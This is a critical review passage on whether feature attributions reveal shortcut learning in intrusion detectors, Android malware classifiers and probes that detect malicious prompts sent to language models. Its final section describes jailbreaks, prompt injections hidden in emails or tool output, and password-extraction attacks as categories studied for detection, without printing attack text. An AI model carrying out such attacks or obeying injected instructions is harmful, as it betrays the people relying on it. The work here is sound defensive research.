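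An Extra Tree classifier trained on BoT-IoT was tested on ToN-IoT and UNSW-NB15. On both test datasets, every feature except MAX_TTL had a SHAP value of zero. On ToN-IoT, high MAX_TTL values counted towards an attack and low values towards benign traffic, as in a detector with a single threshold, and F1 was 85.50%. On UNSW-NB15, nearly all MAX_TTL values counted towards benign traffic, and F1 was 4.90%.

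The ranking was therefore perfectly stable, with the same feature first and no other feature contributing, but the detector performed far worse. SHAP is computed from the detector's outputs, not the true labels, so it can't show whether a high MAX_TTL still indicates an attack when the traffic comes from another network. Testing this requires labelled data from that network.

Evidence from a different version of UNSW-NB15 supports the suspicion that TTL is a shortcut. Bouke and colleagues found that source TTL alone separated benign from attack flows in that version with an AUC of 0.989, which they attribute to the test network. A detector could do very well on this dataset by learning which machines sent the attacks.

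Layeghy and Portmann interpret the SHAP values on UNSW-NB15 as showing that the detector labelled almost everything benign. The SHAP values alone don't establish this, because the study doesn't name its reference data. If the reference data came from BoT-IoT, the detector's average output on it would be an attack probability close to 1, and a shift from there towards benign might not change the label.

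The feed-forward network trained on BoT-IoT is harder to explain. On BoT-IoT, the most important feature was the protocol, with a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.005. On UNSW-NB15, flow duration came first at 0.014, and the protocol fell to fifth even though its value rose to 0.008. Layeghy and Portmann say the network behaves entirely differently on the two datasets. However, the network's weights were the same on both, and a faithful global attribution can change when the inputs do.

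This network also had the same F1 as Extra Tree on all three unfamiliar datasets, so the two probably gave nearly the same labels, even though SHAP ranked different features first for each. If the network's outputs are probabilities, average contributions of 0.005 to 0.014 may be too small to change many labels. The ranking would then mostly describe small changes in confidence.

Layeghy and Portmann conclude that simple rules such as the MAX_TTL threshold are the main reason detectors fail on other datasets. The SHAP values make this plausible, but they examined only three pairs of results in detail, chosen for their contrast. Testing the explanation would require retraining detectors without MAX_TTL, which they didn't do.

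### Removing the suspect features

Kılıç and Şengül ran that kind of experiment with ports. They trained a Random Forest and XGBoost on CICIDS2017 to distinguish benign traffic and seven types of attack, then tested them on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 without retraining. They report an in-domain macro-F1 of about 0.90 in the abstract, but values up to 0.994 in the results section. On the 2018 data, macro-F1 fell to 0.127 for the Random Forest and 0.119 for XGBoost.

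Accuracy stayed around 0.83, but Sarhan and colleagues report that 83.07% of the flows in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 are benign. A detector that labelled every flow benign would have an accuracy of 0.83 and a macro-F1 of about 0.113 over eight classes, so both detectors were close to useless on the new data.

Kılıç and Şengül then computed SHAP values on CICIDS2017 and retrained the Random Forest on smaller sets of features.

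| Features given to the Random Forest | Macro-F1 on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 |
|---|---|
| All 80 | 0.1273 |
| Top 20 by SHAP | 0.1663 |
| The 10 in the top 20 of both models | 0.1653 |
| Top 20 by SHAP, without ports | 0.2079 |
| 20 chosen by hand, without SHAP | 0.1223 |

The best result, a macro-F1 of 0.208 over eight classes, is still poor. Macro-F1 is the mean of the F1 scores for each class, so if benign traffic scores about 0.9, the seven attack types average about 0.11. The improvement came partly from denial-of-service attacks, which overload a service, and brute-force attacks, which guess passwords.

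Selecting features by SHAP may have helped the Random Forest, but the experiments had few controls. The hand-picked set shows that using fewer features doesn't always help, but it doesn't show how 20 random features would do. All the experiments used the same random seed, so some of the differences could be ordinary variation between training runs. XGBoost didn't improve, and its macro-F1 stayed between 0.114 and 0.119 for every set of features tested.

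The port result shows most clearly how finding a shortcut differs from fixing it. SHAP ranked ports among the most influential features, and the Random Forest may well have relied on them. Selecting features by SHAP therefore kept ports. Kılıç and Şengül removed them because ports can reflect which services a particular network runs, a reason that didn't come from the SHAP values.

A milder fix is to keep the ports but make them less specific. Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, trained four small detectors on traffic from industrial devices and tested them on two other industrial datasets. They replaced each port number with one of four categories: none, below 1024, 1024 to 49151, or higher. SHAP showed that the two best models relied overwhelmingly on these categories. The most influential category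 was 96 times as common in the training dataset's attack traffic as in that of one test dataset, and 435 times as common as in that of the other. SHAP thus helped to reveal that grouping the ports had not removed the shortcut.

Leaving out ports altogether isn't enough either. Hakim and colleagues report that Bilal and colleagues (2026) excluded ports and addresses from a test on three industrial datasets and still found macro-F1 losses of up to 30 points. Other features also differ between networks, and a detector can't learn about attacks missing from its training data.

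More promising fixes use data from other networks. Hakim and colleagues retrained their detectors on small labelled samples from one of the target networks, but the recovery in performance varied considerably between model designs. They also describe XeNIDS, a 2022 framework for evaluating detectors across several datasets. Apruzzese, Pajola and Conti, who developed it, showed that it could extend the range of attacks a detector finds without further labelling. The improvement comes from the additional data, though SHAP can help check what such a detector has learned.

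### Stable rankings from detectors that fail

Kılıç and Şengül also tested whether SHAP rankings depend on the number of flows explained. They compared samples of 400 and 10,000 flows from CICIDS2017, each with equal numbers from each class. The Random Forest's top 20 features were identical in the two samples, and the Spearman correlation between the rankings was 0.991. For XGBoost, 17 of the top 20 matched. Two random rankings of 80 features would share five of their top 20 on average.

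This result can reduce computation considerably. In *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (Tolay, 2026), computing SHAP values for 5,000 flows took 701 seconds with a Random Forest and 1.5 seconds with XGBoost. But the result is no evidence that attributions transfer across datasets, because the detector and dataset stayed the same. The comparison tested only how precisely a sample estimates the average SHAP values. The Random Forest's macro-F1 fell to 0.127 on the 2018 data even though its top 20 features were perfectly stable in this comparison.

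Retraining the detector is a harder test of stability. Bouke and colleagues randomly divided each dataset into five parts, or folds, and trained five detectors, each with a different fold left out. The SHAP rankings had Spearman correlations of 0.84 to 0.94. This is repeat-run agreement, and it is easier to achieve here because any two detectors share three quarters of their training flows. The random division can also put flows from the same attack campaign in every fold, which makes agreement easier still.

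A LightGBM detector failed on a later day of the same dataset despite high agreement between folds. In the random split of CICIDS2017, it found 99.8% of the attacks. When Bouke and colleagues trained it on Monday to Thursday and tested it on Friday, it found 8.1%. Friday's attacks were port scans and floods from many machines, which the earlier days only partly covered. The detector still ranked most attacks above most benign flows, with an AUC of 0.86, but most attacks scored too low to trigger an alert.

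Feature rankings also changed between datasets. Bouke and colleagues added features that measure how varied a flow's traffic is, including one for the mix of control flags in its packets. The control-flag feature ranked first on CICIDS2017 but wasn't in the top ten on the 2018 dataset, although it was defined the same way in both. They trained and explained a separate detector on each dataset, so the change could come from the detector, the traffic or the reference data.

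Layeghy and Portmann offer some evidence that stable attributions predict transfer. Across the 16 combinations of training and test data, mean SHAP values varied much more for Isolation Forest than for the two one-class SVMs. Isolation Forest also lost about 50 points of F1 on unfamiliar datasets, compared with 17 or 18 for the SVMs. However, the two SVMs are versions of the same method with almost identical results, so this effectively compares only two methods. A detector that learned very little could also have stable attributions and little performance to lose.

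Stability can also mean that an attribution changes little when the input does. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, measured this on four security datasets: one of phishing links and three of network traffic. They changed the inputs by increasing amounts $\varepsilon$ and recorded $\bar D(\varepsilon)$, the average change in SHAP values. Their Explainability Stability Index is

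$$\text{ESI}=1-\frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\max}}\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}}\frac{\bar D(\varepsilon)}{\bar D(\varepsilon_{\max})}\,d\varepsilon$$

The index is 0.5 if the attributions change in proportion to the input, and close to 0 if most of the change happens as soon as the input moves slightly. It was between 0.14 and 0.29 for Random Forests and between 0.06 and 0.16 for XGBoost. With the ten values of $\varepsilon$ in the study, the lowest possible index is about 0.06 if the change in attributions never shrinks as $\varepsilon$ grows. Where XGBoost's index was 0.06, its attributions had therefore changed about as much after the smallest alteration as after the largest.

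The index doesn't measure how large the changes are, because it divides them by the change at $\varepsilon_{\max}$. Two detectors could have the same index even if SHAP values change by 0.01 in one and 0.5 in the other. Rajhans and Khawarev therefore warn against drawing strong conclusions from comparisons between models. Their results also come from single runs.

Tolay measured stability differently and also found that a Random Forest's attributions were more stable overall than XGBoost's. He altered flows slightly, kept only the changes that left the prediction the same, and compared the SHAP values before and after. He notes that stability doesn't prove a model relies on appropriate features. A detector that uses only MAX_TTL could do very well on such a test if the alterations didn't change MAX_TTL.

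### Disagreement between methods and correlated features

Attribution methods often disagree about intrusion detectors, and correlated features are one likely reason. A flow's total size, for example, is the number of packets multiplied by their average size. If an attack consists of identical packets, the packet count and total size contain the same information. SHAP might rank one first and LIME the other, even though both features measure the volume of traffic. On another network, where packet sizes vary, the two features would be less interchangeable. The methods could therefore agree more on one dataset than on another for reasons that have little to do with whether the detector transfers.

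Dietz, Schleicher and colleagues (2025), in *I Choose You*, tested whether selecting features before training would make SHAP and LIME agree more. They used six selection methods to pick ten features from each of three traffic datasets, then trained a Random Forest and a small neural network. They measured agreement by counting how many of the top five features the two explanations shared with the same sign. On synthetic data with exact copies of features, grouping correlated features and keeping one from each group increased agreement. On real traffic, selection sometimes increased agreement and sometimes reduced it, and the gains over using all the features were modest.

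Even those gains may overstate the benefit, because selecting features also raises the overlap expected by chance. Ignoring signs, two random top-five lists would share about 6% of their features on average if drawn from the original 77 features of CICIDS2017, but 50% if drawn from the ten selected ones.

SHAP and LIME can also agree when the detector is bad. In one of the synthetic experiments, choosing features at random produced the highest agreement on the order of the top features, but much lower accuracy. Dietz and colleagues suggest that the random choice may have kept one useful feature among several poor ones, which would make it easy for the two methods to agree on which came first.

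In *Evaluating the Generalization Gaps of Intrusion Detection Systems Across DoS Attack Variants*, Jameel, Marwah and colleagues (2025) removed the correlation between features by replacing them with principal components, which are uncorrelated combinations of the originals. They trained detectors on one kind of denial-of-service attack and tested them on three others from the same dataset. Using SHAP, they found that the detectors relied on fixed components that didn't generalise well. But each component can mix many features, so an analyst can't tell from this result which property of the traffic to remove.

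In *A Critical Assessment of Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection*, Subasi, Cree and colleagues (2024) tested whether important features transfer between classifiers. They trained a classifier on only the features that another classifier or an explanation method ranked highest, then measured its performance. They also compared rankings from SHAP with those from permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values and measures how much performance falls. The top features usually differed between methods. Correlated features and training settings also affected the rankings.

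Faithful explanations should differ when classifiers rely on different features, so Subasi and colleagues go too far in concluding that attributions have no tangible use in cybersecurity. The disagreement does make it risky to treat one ranking as a list of what distinguishes attacks from benign traffic. But a ranking can still help find suspect features, as it did with ports, which Kılıç and Şengül could then remove and test on another dataset.

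## Android malware: explanations when the classes come from different years

The traffic datasets in the last section differed in network, attacks and format, so a change in an attribution could have several causes. Liu, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable AI for Android Malware Detection*, ran a more controlled test that varied the years the apps came from. When the malicious and benign apps came from different years, detectors scored 98% to 99%, largely by distinguishing old apps from new ones. An accurate explanation of such a detector can therefore contain almost nothing about malicious behaviour.

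Researchers often create this mismatch by accident. Most malware collections are not updated after release, whereas anyone can download current benign apps from Google Play. Liu and colleagues list six published detectors whose papers give the dates, and in all six the malware was mostly older than the benign apps. One detector, which used malware from 2010 to 2016 and benign apps from 2019, had a reported accuracy of 98.7%.

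### Three detectors and five combinations of dates

Liu and colleagues sampled 33,000 malicious and 132,000 benign apps, dated 2010 to 2020, from AndroZoo, a large public archive. The labels came from VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus engines. The researchers then rebuilt three approaches that explain their own predictions.

Drebin reads an app's compiled code and its manifest, which declares the app's permissions and components. It records which of a large number of features are present, such as permissions, network addresses and API calls (requests to the Android system). Its classifier is a linear support vector machine (SVM), and each feature's attribution is its weight times its value, as for the spam filter in the first section.

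XMal uses only 154 features (94 API calls and 60 permissions). An attention layer weights these features before a small neural network classifies the app, and the weights are the attribution. They are always positive, so they can't show which class a feature counts towards.

The third approach comes from Fan and colleagues, who compared five explanation methods that work with any classifier. Liu and colleagues applied one of these methods, LIME, to several kinds of classifier, including a neural network, a Random Forest and an SVM. They used XMal's features because Fan and colleagues had not published their full feature list.

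They trained and tested each detector with five combinations of dates. Each combination had equal numbers of malicious and benign apps, with 33,000 of each in the first combination and 9,000 of each in each of the other four.

| Malicious apps from | Benign apps from | Drebin's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2020 | 2010–2020 | 92.4% |
| 2018–2020 | 2018–2020 | 92.6% |
| 2010–2012 | 2010–2012 | 95.4% |
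| 2018–2020 | 2010–2012 | 99.1% |
| 2010–2012 | 2018–2020 | 99.3% |

The last four rows pair malware and benign apps from the same two periods in every combination. Drebin misclassified 4.7% of the apps when both classes were old and 7.4% when both were new, but less than 1% when one class was old and the other new. The improvement must therefore come from the mismatch in periods. With old malware and new benign apps, XMal and the classifiers explained with LIME scored between 98.1% and 98.7%.

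### The same feature on opposite sides

To see what Drebin had learned, Liu and colleagues used Android's developer documentation to identify time-specific features. Some didn't exist when the older apps came out. Others had since been removed from Android or deprecated (still usable, but Google advises against it). The table shows the average attribution of four such features. A positive value counts towards the class in the column heading.

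| Feature | Change | New malware | Old benign | Old malware | New benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google advertising component | Added 2013 | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.92 |
| Permission to read external storage | Added 2012 | 1.13 | −0.03 | −0.18 | 0.54 |
| Call that reads the device ID | Deprecated 2017 | −0.03 | 0.05 | 0.44 | −0.16 |
| HttpPost, used to send data to a website | Deprecated 2015 | −0.03 | 0.10 | 0.38 | −0.36 |

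The first two columns of numbers come from the detector trained on new malware and old benign apps, and the last two from the detector trained on old malware and new benign apps. The advertising component counted 0.59 towards malware when the malware was new and 0.92 towards benign when the benign apps were new. An app from 2012 could hardly contain a component that Google added in 2013, so either detector could use it to recognise new apps.

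The call that reads the device ID is more likely to mislead an analyst, because spyware has an obvious use for a phone's unique identifier and the original studies of Drebin and XMal had also linked this call to malware. Yet the call counted towards benign when the benign apps were the older ones. An analyst who saw only the detector trained on old malware would probably have found its explanation convincing.

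A deprecated feature can be a weak sign of age. Drebin gives each feature one weight, so the two averages for a detector should be roughly proportional to how often the feature occurs in each class. The values of 0.38 and −0.36 therefore suggest that HttpPost was almost as common in the new benign apps as in the old malware. It could have affected many apps' scores while doing little to separate the classes.

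Liu and colleagues also counted how many apps had a time-specific feature among their ten highest-ranked features. The table gives the shares for Drebin.

| Dates | Added: malware | Added: benign | Removed: malware | Removed: benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both classes new | 14.0% | 11.0% | 90.1% | 37.3% |
| Both classes old | 48.2% | 67.0% | 35.4% | 15.8% |
| New malware, old benign | 92.6% | 9.7% | 30.2% | 43.1% |
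| Old malware, new benign | 18.3% | 90.5% | 84.5% | 25.0% |

Added features separated the classes far more sharply when the dates differed. The removed features, which here include deprecated ones, are harder to interpret. When both classes were new, 90.1% of the malware had a removed feature among its ten top-ranked features, compared with 37.3% of the benign apps. A difference in dates can't explain that gap, but malware authors may reuse old code or find some deprecated calls especially useful. A time-specific feature near the top of a ranking is therefore weak evidence that a detector has learned to separate apps by date, unless the ranking changes when the dates match.

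The evidence from the other detectors is weaker. With old malware and new benign apps, added features ranked highly for 77% to 83% of the benign apps but at most 2.4% of the malware. Removed features ranked highly for 77% to 82% of the apps in both classes, so they hardly distinguished the two.

### Swapping the dates

If Drebin had learned to tell old apps from new ones, it should fail when the ages of the two classes are swapped. Liu and colleagues trained it on old malware and new benign apps, then tested it on new malware and old benign apps. Its accuracy fell to 14%, compared with 50% for random guessing. When they trained it on new malware and old benign apps and swapped the ages for testing, its accuracy fell to 9.7%.

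The first detector found only 4.9% of the malware and the second 3.5%. Given their accuracies, they must also have flagged about 77% and 84% of the benign apps. These results are stronger evidence of a date shortcut than the attributions are, because they don't depend on an explanation method. But a detector that used only an app's age, and identified it correctly 99% of the time, would have scored about 1%. Drebin may also have learned a little about malware, or it may have recognised age less well in apps of the other class.

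Gaps of six years or more between the classes are extreme, so Liu and colleagues also tried smaller ones. They paired malware from 2010 with benign apps from each year from 2010 to 2020 in turn. Accuracy and F1 tended to rise as the gap grew, whether malware made up 20%, 50% or 80% of the apps. The share of benign apps with an added feature in the top ten also rose. Smaller mismatches can therefore inflate the results too, though this experiment used malware from only one year.

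### Faithful to the detector, uninformative about malware

The two detectors used the advertising component in opposite ways because they had learned from different apps (question 3 in the first section). Drebin's attributions are faithful, since weight times value is exactly what a feature adds to a linear classifier's score. A change in reference data can't explain the reversal, because the method always measures from zero, the value for an absent feature.

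But as with "Posting" in the newsgroups, a faithful attribution doesn't explain why the feature predicts the label. Liu and colleagues could recognise the advertising component as a sign of an app's age because they knew when Google had added it.

Android's release history didn't identify every feature that indicated an app's age. When Drebin was trained on malware from 2010 and benign apps from 2020, three of its top ten features for benign apps were on the list of added features. The other seven also had high attributions only when the benign apps were recent, although the documentation didn't explain why. Removing the known time-specific features might therefore leave much of the shortcut in place. Using fewer features doesn't guarantee its removal either, since XMal reached 98.2% accuracy with only 154.

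### Time-aware evaluation

Researchers had suspected the problem before anyone used attributions to examine it. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, warned that a detector may learn to separate periods instead of malware from benign apps. They proposed three rules for a realistic test:

1. Every app in the training data is older than every app in the test data.
2. Within each test period, the malicious and benign apps come from the same window of time.
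3. The share of malware in the test data is close to its share in the real world, which they put at about 10% for Android.

Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiments in an extended version of *TESSERACT*, using 259,230 apps instead of 129,728. The table shows Drebin's F1 with 10% malware in both the training and test data.

| Test | Original | Extended |
|---|---|---|
| Random split, all years mixed | 0.91 | 0.85 |
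| Classes from different periods | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| All three rules followed | 0.58 | 0.47 |

Taking the classes from different periods raised F1 above the realistic result in the original experiment and lowered it in the extended one. The swapped tests suggest this may be because a date shortcut helps when the test data have the same mismatch as the training data and hurts otherwise. A detector that has learned dates therefore won't always have a suspiciously high score.

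Kan and colleagues recommend following the second rule in the training data too. They say that breaking it there doesn't bias the test, but may make the detector sensitive to irrelevant differences between the classes. That is a serious problem for anyone interpreting attributions, because a realistic test can show that such a detector performs badly without making its explanations more informative about malware.

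Liu and colleagues split the apps at random and made half of them malicious, which broke the first and third rules in all five combinations, so the 92.4% is not a realistic estimate of Drebin's accuracy. Comparing the combinations is still useful because all five share these faults.

Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Out from the Tesseract*, found striking differences in performance between two Android datasets that covered the same years. A test across datasets has to match the dates, but other differences in how people collected the apps can still affect what a detector learns.

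### How attributions change as malware evolves

Attributions can also change because of concept drift, even when both classes come from the same period. In *Drift Forensics of Malware Classifiers*, Chow, Kan and colleagues (2023) studied the five largest malware families in a dataset from 2014 to 2018. They trained a linear SVM on the first six months of data. For each later month, they trained a second SVM on the same data plus half of that month's apps. They then compared the features the two SVMs used for malware that only the second detected, which showed what the first had missed.

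Two families, Airpush and Dnotua, caused most of the decline in performance. Dnotua was absent from the first six months. For the Dnotua apps that the first SVM missed, the average weight of the address googletagmanager.com was 0.69 in the first SVM and 41.65 in the second. That address belongs to a legitimate tracking tool found in 88.6% of Dnotua apps and 39.2% of benign apps. The attribution identified a useful clue to one family, but it does not describe malicious behaviour.

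Of the two families that Chow and colleagues describe in detail, the one with more stable features was also detected better. An SVM trained on early Revmob apps detected all the later ones, and the same two addresses stayed at the top of the feature ranking. An SVM trained on early Airpush apps detected only 51.4% of the later ones, and most of the top five features changed. Top-k overlap alone would have made this contrast look small, because the top five features in the first month and month 31 had two in common for Revmob and one for Airpush.

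In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tracked SHAP feature rankings using more than a million apps from 2013 to 2025. The Jaccard distance between the top 100 features in consecutive months was close to 0.9, so the two lists shared about 18 features. Haque and colleagues take this as evidence that the features the model relies on change considerably.

Some of that change is probably noise. Haque and colleagues explained only 100 apps for each month, using 100 reference apps, and they don't compare these results with a second sample from the same month. In the experiments by Warnecke and colleagues, two SHAP runs on the same Drebin+ input shared only about a quarter of their top ten features. Changing the reference apps each month could also change the SHAP values even if the detector stayed the same. Still, the monthly rankings agreed better than chance, since two random lists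 drawn from the 4,561 features would share about two.

Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) built a newer benchmark, *McNdroid*, that combines features from an app's files, its behaviour when run and the structure of its code. They report that feature importance changed over time, and that benign apps drifted more than malware. Chow and colleagues, however, had found that changes in benign apps contributed little to their detector's decline. Both findings can be true, because a feature can become more or less common without affecting a detector much. *McNdroid* also covers a longer period, and its largest shifts were in code structure, which the earlier study didn't use.

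Drift in practice may also depend less on new features than the experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests. In *Is It Overkill?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues separated the effect of features that first appear in later samples from the effect of changes in existing features. Changes in existing features caused most of the decline in performance, while new features had little or no effect. The advertising component is a clear example of a date shortcut partly because one class in Liu and colleagues' experiment was too old to contain it.

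Some studies use explanations to judge whether a detector will cope with drift. *HYDRA* (2026) tested a graph neural network trained only on older apps by removing the parts of newer apps that its explanations ranked as important. This rarely changed the prediction (the average necessity score was 0.0639), which the study takes as a sign that the network relied on spurious correlations. However, the explanations may have missed the features that mattered, or other features may have carried the same information. A spurious feature can also score highly on this test, because removing the advertising component would change the prediction of a detector that relied only on it.

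Labels from a later period allow a more direct check. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) tests whether each feature that is significantly associated with malware or benign software in the training data keeps the same association in the next batch. This test needs no attribution method or knowledge of Android's release history, and it can detect a feature that switches from indicating malware to indicating benign software, or the reverse. But if the next batch also combines old malware with new benign apps, the advertising component will still look like a stable sign of a benign app.

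## Malicious-prompt detection: testing features by leaving out whole datasets

Liu and colleagues could recognise some date shortcuts because they knew when Google had added each Android feature, but prompts sent to a language model have no such release history. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, instead looked for features whose weight in a classifier depended on a single dataset. This workshop paper from the security company Zenity addresses question 3 in the first section, whether classifiers trained on different data rely on the same features. When Fomin left one dataset out of training, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features lost at least half their weight. But removing those 14 features hardly changed performance, so they may not be why detectors do worse on new datasets.

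### Prompts, probes and sparse features

Fomin trained detectors to separate benign prompts from four kinds of malicious ones. Harmful requests ask for restricted content, and jailbreaks are meant to get around a model's safety training. Prompt injections are meant to override the instructions a model was given, often from inside an email or web page that it is processing. Extraction attacks are meant to obtain hidden information, such as a password in those instructions.

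The benchmark combines 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. For most of the results, Fomin merged one very small dataset into a similar one, leaving 17. Six of these contain only malicious prompts, five only benign ones and six both. The single-class datasets make shortcuts easy to learn. For example, every email from the Enron collection is labelled benign, so any feature that detects Enron emails predicts their label perfectly.

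The detectors are linear probes. A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a series of layers, each of which represents a token as a list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on these activations while the language model stays fixed. For Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, Fomin used the 4,096 activations from the final layer at the end of the user's message. If $h_j$ is an activation, $w_j$ its coefficient and $b$ a constant, the probe computes

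$$p(\text{malicious})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}},\qquad s=\sum_j w_jh_j+b$$

Each activation contributes $w_jh_j$ to the score $s$, as each feature did in the spam filter. But these contributions are hard to interpret because a single activation can respond to several unrelated concepts.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) converts the activations into a much longer list of features, nearly all of which are zero for any given token. It is trained to reconstruct the activations accurately from only a few active features. The SAE for Llama has 131,072 features, of which about 47 are active per token. Researchers work out what a feature represents by looking at the texts that activate it most. A probe trained on SAE features $z_j$ gives each feature an attribution of $w_jz_j$.

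The number of shortcuts in a probe depends partly on the SAE, since another SAE might have given different features. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) notes that SAEs trained from different random seeds can learn very different sets of features, and that some features capture artefacts of the data used to train the SAE.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Ordinary cross-validation divides the prompts at random, so a probe is trained and tested on prompts from the same datasets. Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing holds one dataset out of training and tests the probe on it. Fomin compared the two methods on four language models. The table gives the AUC for each method.

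| Language model | Cross-validation | LODO | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

For Llama, the classifier scores a benign prompt above a malicious one in about 1 of every 250 pairs under cross-validation, but about 1 of every 11 under LODO. The true gaps may be slightly larger, because Fomin chose the layer for each model by LODO accuracy.

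The average hides large differences between datasets. Six of the datasets have official test sets, which make it possible to compare the Llama probe's performance on familiar and unfamiliar sources.

| Dataset | Malicious | Accuracy, same source in training | Accuracy, LODO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
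| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |

A high LODO score can also mislead. The Llama probe detected 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a dataset of injections in the output of software tools. All of InjecAgent's prompts are malicious, and no other dataset in the benchmark focuses on tool output. A probe that flagged all tool output would have done just as well. The probe for the smallest Qwen model detected none of the InjecAgent attacks.

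LODO doesn't guarantee that the test data are completely new, either. When Fomin left out AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the training data still included HarmBench, which contains similar requests. Leaving out the whole category reduced accuracy on the two datasets from 71.1% to 44.6%. Also, 10.5% of the benchmark consists of benign prompts duplicated exactly across datasets, so a probe may have been trained on some of the benign prompts it is tested on.

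### One AUC from many classifiers

The AUC of 0.912 combines scores from 17 probes, one for each dataset left out, and these scores may not be comparable. Suppose one probe gives a malicious prompt 0.9 and a benign one 0.6, while another gives a malicious prompt 0.5 and a benign one 0.1. Each probe ranks its own test data perfectly. But in the combined data, the second probe's malicious prompt scores below the first probe's benign one, so one of the four malicious-benign pairs is in the wrong order and the AUC is 0.75.

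*Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) describes a common cause of this problem. Leaving out malicious examples reduces the malicious share of the training data, which tends to lower the scores of the left-out examples when they should be high. In the prompt benchmark, the training data are about 41% malicious without Mosscap and 52% without Dolly, a large benign dataset. Fomin gave the two classes equal weight in training, which should remove much of this bias. But the best threshold for flagging a prompt still ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets, so the probes' scores were on different scales.

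Part of the 8.4-point gap could therefore come from combining the scores. *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) warns that combining scores can bias AUC badly. Calculating AUC within each dataset avoids the problem, but only six of the datasets contain both classes. Within those six, AUC ranged from 0.655 on BIPIA, a set of indirect injections, to 0.994 on SafeGuard. So some of the failures are real failures to rank malicious prompts above benign ones, even if the size of the overall gap is uncertain.

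### Identifying the source dataset

To test whether the probes could have used the source of a prompt as a shortcut, Fomin trained another classifier to identify which of the 18 datasets each prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time with SAE features and 89.1% with the final-layer activations. Fomin compares these figures with 5.6% for a uniform guess. Always guessing the largest dataset would be right about 14% of the time.

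High accuracy here doesn't prove that the features are artefacts. Mosscap consists of attempts to extract a password, so a classifier could legitimately identify it from the attack itself. It could also take a shortcut by using the system prompt (the instructions that come before the user's message), which is the same for every Mosscap prompt.

Llama's activations can contain information about which dataset a prompt came from without the malicious-prompt probe using it. To test whether the probe used it, Fomin removed the 16 directions in the activations that best distinguished the datasets, then retrained the probe. Performance under LODO fell by 1.75 points, compared with an average of 0.02 points after removing 16 random directions. The effect varied between datasets, from a gain of 21.4 points on LLMail, a set of injections in emails, to a loss of 34.4 points on InjecAgent.

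Fomin concludes that the information that identifies a prompt's dataset overlaps with the information the probe needs to detect attacks. Some overlap is almost inevitable in this benchmark, since 11 of the 17 datasets contain only one class. For example, a direction that separates Enron from Mosscap also separates benign prompts from malicious ones. Repeating the test on datasets that all contain both classes would show how much of the overlap comes from the benchmark.

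### Coefficient retention

Fomin then measured how much each SAE feature's coefficient depended on any one dataset. If $w_j$ is the coefficient of feature $j$ when the probe trains on all the datasets, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its coefficient without dataset $i$, the feature's retention is

$$r_j=\min_i\frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

Suppose a feature has a coefficient of 2.0 with all the data, 1.9 without dataset A, 2.2 without dataset B and 0.3 without dataset C. The ratios are 0.95, 1.10 and 0.15, so its retention is 0.15. Most of the evidence that this feature indicates malice comes from dataset C.

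Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest coefficients in the Llama probe, 14 (28%) were shortcuts. That share falls to 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and rises to 56% with a cut-off of 0.7. It also varies with the number of features counted. At the 0.5 cut-off, 25% of the top 20 and 43% of the top 200 were shortcuts. For Gemma, 44% of the top 50 were shortcuts, but the language model, layer and SAE all differed, so the comparison doesn't show that Gemma's probe relies more on shortcuts.

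The coefficients were otherwise fairly stable. Their Spearman correlation with those of the full probe averaged 0.89, and 179 of the top 200 features kept the same sign whichever dataset was left out. This agreement is partly due to overlap in the training data. Even the largest dataset contains only about 14% of the prompts, so any two probes in the comparison share most of their training data. The test therefore can't show whether probes trained on entirely separate datasets would rely on the same features.

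Low retention has several possible causes, and only one of them is a shortcut:

- **An artefact of one dataset.** A feature that responds to Mosscap's system prompt loses its value when Mosscap is left out.
- **A rare but genuine attack.** A feature that responds to password requests may also lose its value without Mosscap, because few other prompts in the benchmark ask for a password.
- **Redundant features.** If two features carry much the same information, leaving out a dataset can move weight from one to the other without changing what the probe detects.
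- **Less data.** Coefficients also change when the training set is merely smaller.

The last of these would be easy to check by leaving out the same number of prompts at random and recalculating the retention. Fomin doesn't report such a baseline, so we don't know how many of the 14 features depended on one particular dataset.

A shortcut can also have high retention if two datasets share the same artefact, because the feature keeps its coefficient when either one is left out. Retention is a minimum, so it ignores increases, and a feature whose coefficient triples when one dataset is left out can still count as stable.

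The minimum also tends to fall as the number of datasets grows. Suppose a feature's ratios are drawn at random from a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The expected minimum is then 0.77 with five datasets, 0.64 with 18 and 0.55 with 50. In practice, the ratios may vary less when each dataset is a smaller share of the data, but a cut-off of 0.5 still means different things in benchmarks of different sizes.

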